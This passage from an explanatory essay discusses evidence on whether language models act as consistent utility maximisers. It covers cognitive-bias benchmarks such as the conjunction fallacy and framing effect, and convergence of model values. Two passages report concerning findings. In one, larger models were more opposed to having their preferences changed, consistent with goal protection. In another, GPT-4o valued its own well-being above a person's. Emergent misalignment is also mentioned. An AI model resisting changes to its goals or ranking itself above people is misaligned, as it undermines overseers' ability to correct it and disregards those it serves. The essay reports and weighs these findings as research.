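Mazeika and colleagues expect more capable systems to behave increasingly like agents that maximise a utility function, but Hägele and colleagues expect such systems' failures on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Neither set of experiments is strong evidence about which to expect. Zhou and Ackerman's results show that stated preferences may not motivate a model, and errors on examination questions reveal little about its goals. Inconsistent behaviour can also have a systematic cause, as in emergent misalignment, where the same fine-tuning produced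 hostile answers only some of the time.

### Human-like errors of reasoning

Beliefs can be inconsistent too. Rain and wind together can't be more likely than rain, but people often judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Suppose a model will pay 50 cents for a bet that returns $1 if tomorrow has both rain and wind, and will sell for 40 cents a bet that returns $1 if it rains tomorrow. Anyone who makes both trades with it gains 10 cents whatever the weather, and another dollar if it rains without wind.

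*CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi that GPT-4 committed this fallacy and neglected base rates (how common something is in general) about as often as people do. But the record for older models is mixed. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, a case study from October 2026, cites a paper that reports in its title that human-like reasoning biases emerged in language models "but disappeared in ChatGPT".

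*Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) is a broader test that covers nine biases. One is the framing effect, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same facts are presented as a gain or a loss, such as "90 of 100 patients survive" and "10 of 100 patients die". Another is the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long a project will take despite the record of similar projects. A biased choice scores 1, an ambiguous one 0.5, and the choice that decision theory recommends 0. The scores are averaged, so a lower average means less bias. The test also varies the bias in the user's messages to see whether it affects the model's reasoning.

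A model's performance on one kind of reasoning doesn't show how well it will do on another. The best 2025 models made almost no errors on Poddar and colleagues' syllogisms, but syllogisms don't test how a model weighs probabilities or plans a project. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its errors are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

### Consistency and likeness

The orthogonality thesis is about what an agent's preferences are, not whether they are consistent. The program that runs a building to treat patients and the one that runs it to make paperclips are equally free of cycles. The hotel guest can get rid of her cycle by settling on any of the six possible orders of the three rooms. Greater consistency would therefore make a machine better at pursuing its goal without making the goal any more reasonable. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were more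 opposed to futures in which their own preferences had changed. This fits Bostrom's prediction that agents will protect their goals, though the researchers say it doesn't show that today's models actively resist such changes.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models resembled one another more closely, a result about the content of the models' values. If intelligence itself caused this, it would be evidence for some of the convergence that Armstrong thought unlikely, though Taylor argues from the limits on real reasoners that goals will shift without fully converging. The values that models converge on needn't be good. By Mazeika and colleagues' measurements, GPT-4o valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

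Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the similarity comes largely from shared training data, because developers train their models on much of the same text. Some of it may also come from better measurement. Suppose two models have the same preferences, but half the variation in each one's measured utilities is random noise. The correlation between their measured utilities will be only about 0.5. If noise falls to a tenth of the variation, the correlation rises to about 0.9. More capable models give less noisy answers, so they would look more alike even if their values were no more similar.

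Further training can change what a model prefers. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated assembly of American citizens, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The share of open-ended questions in which it named its highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%, so it mostly kept its modest tendency to follow its preferences. The experiment used one small model, and another language model simulated the citizens. To test whether intelligence makes values converge, researchers would need to train equally capable models on texts that express very different values and see whether their preferences still became similar.
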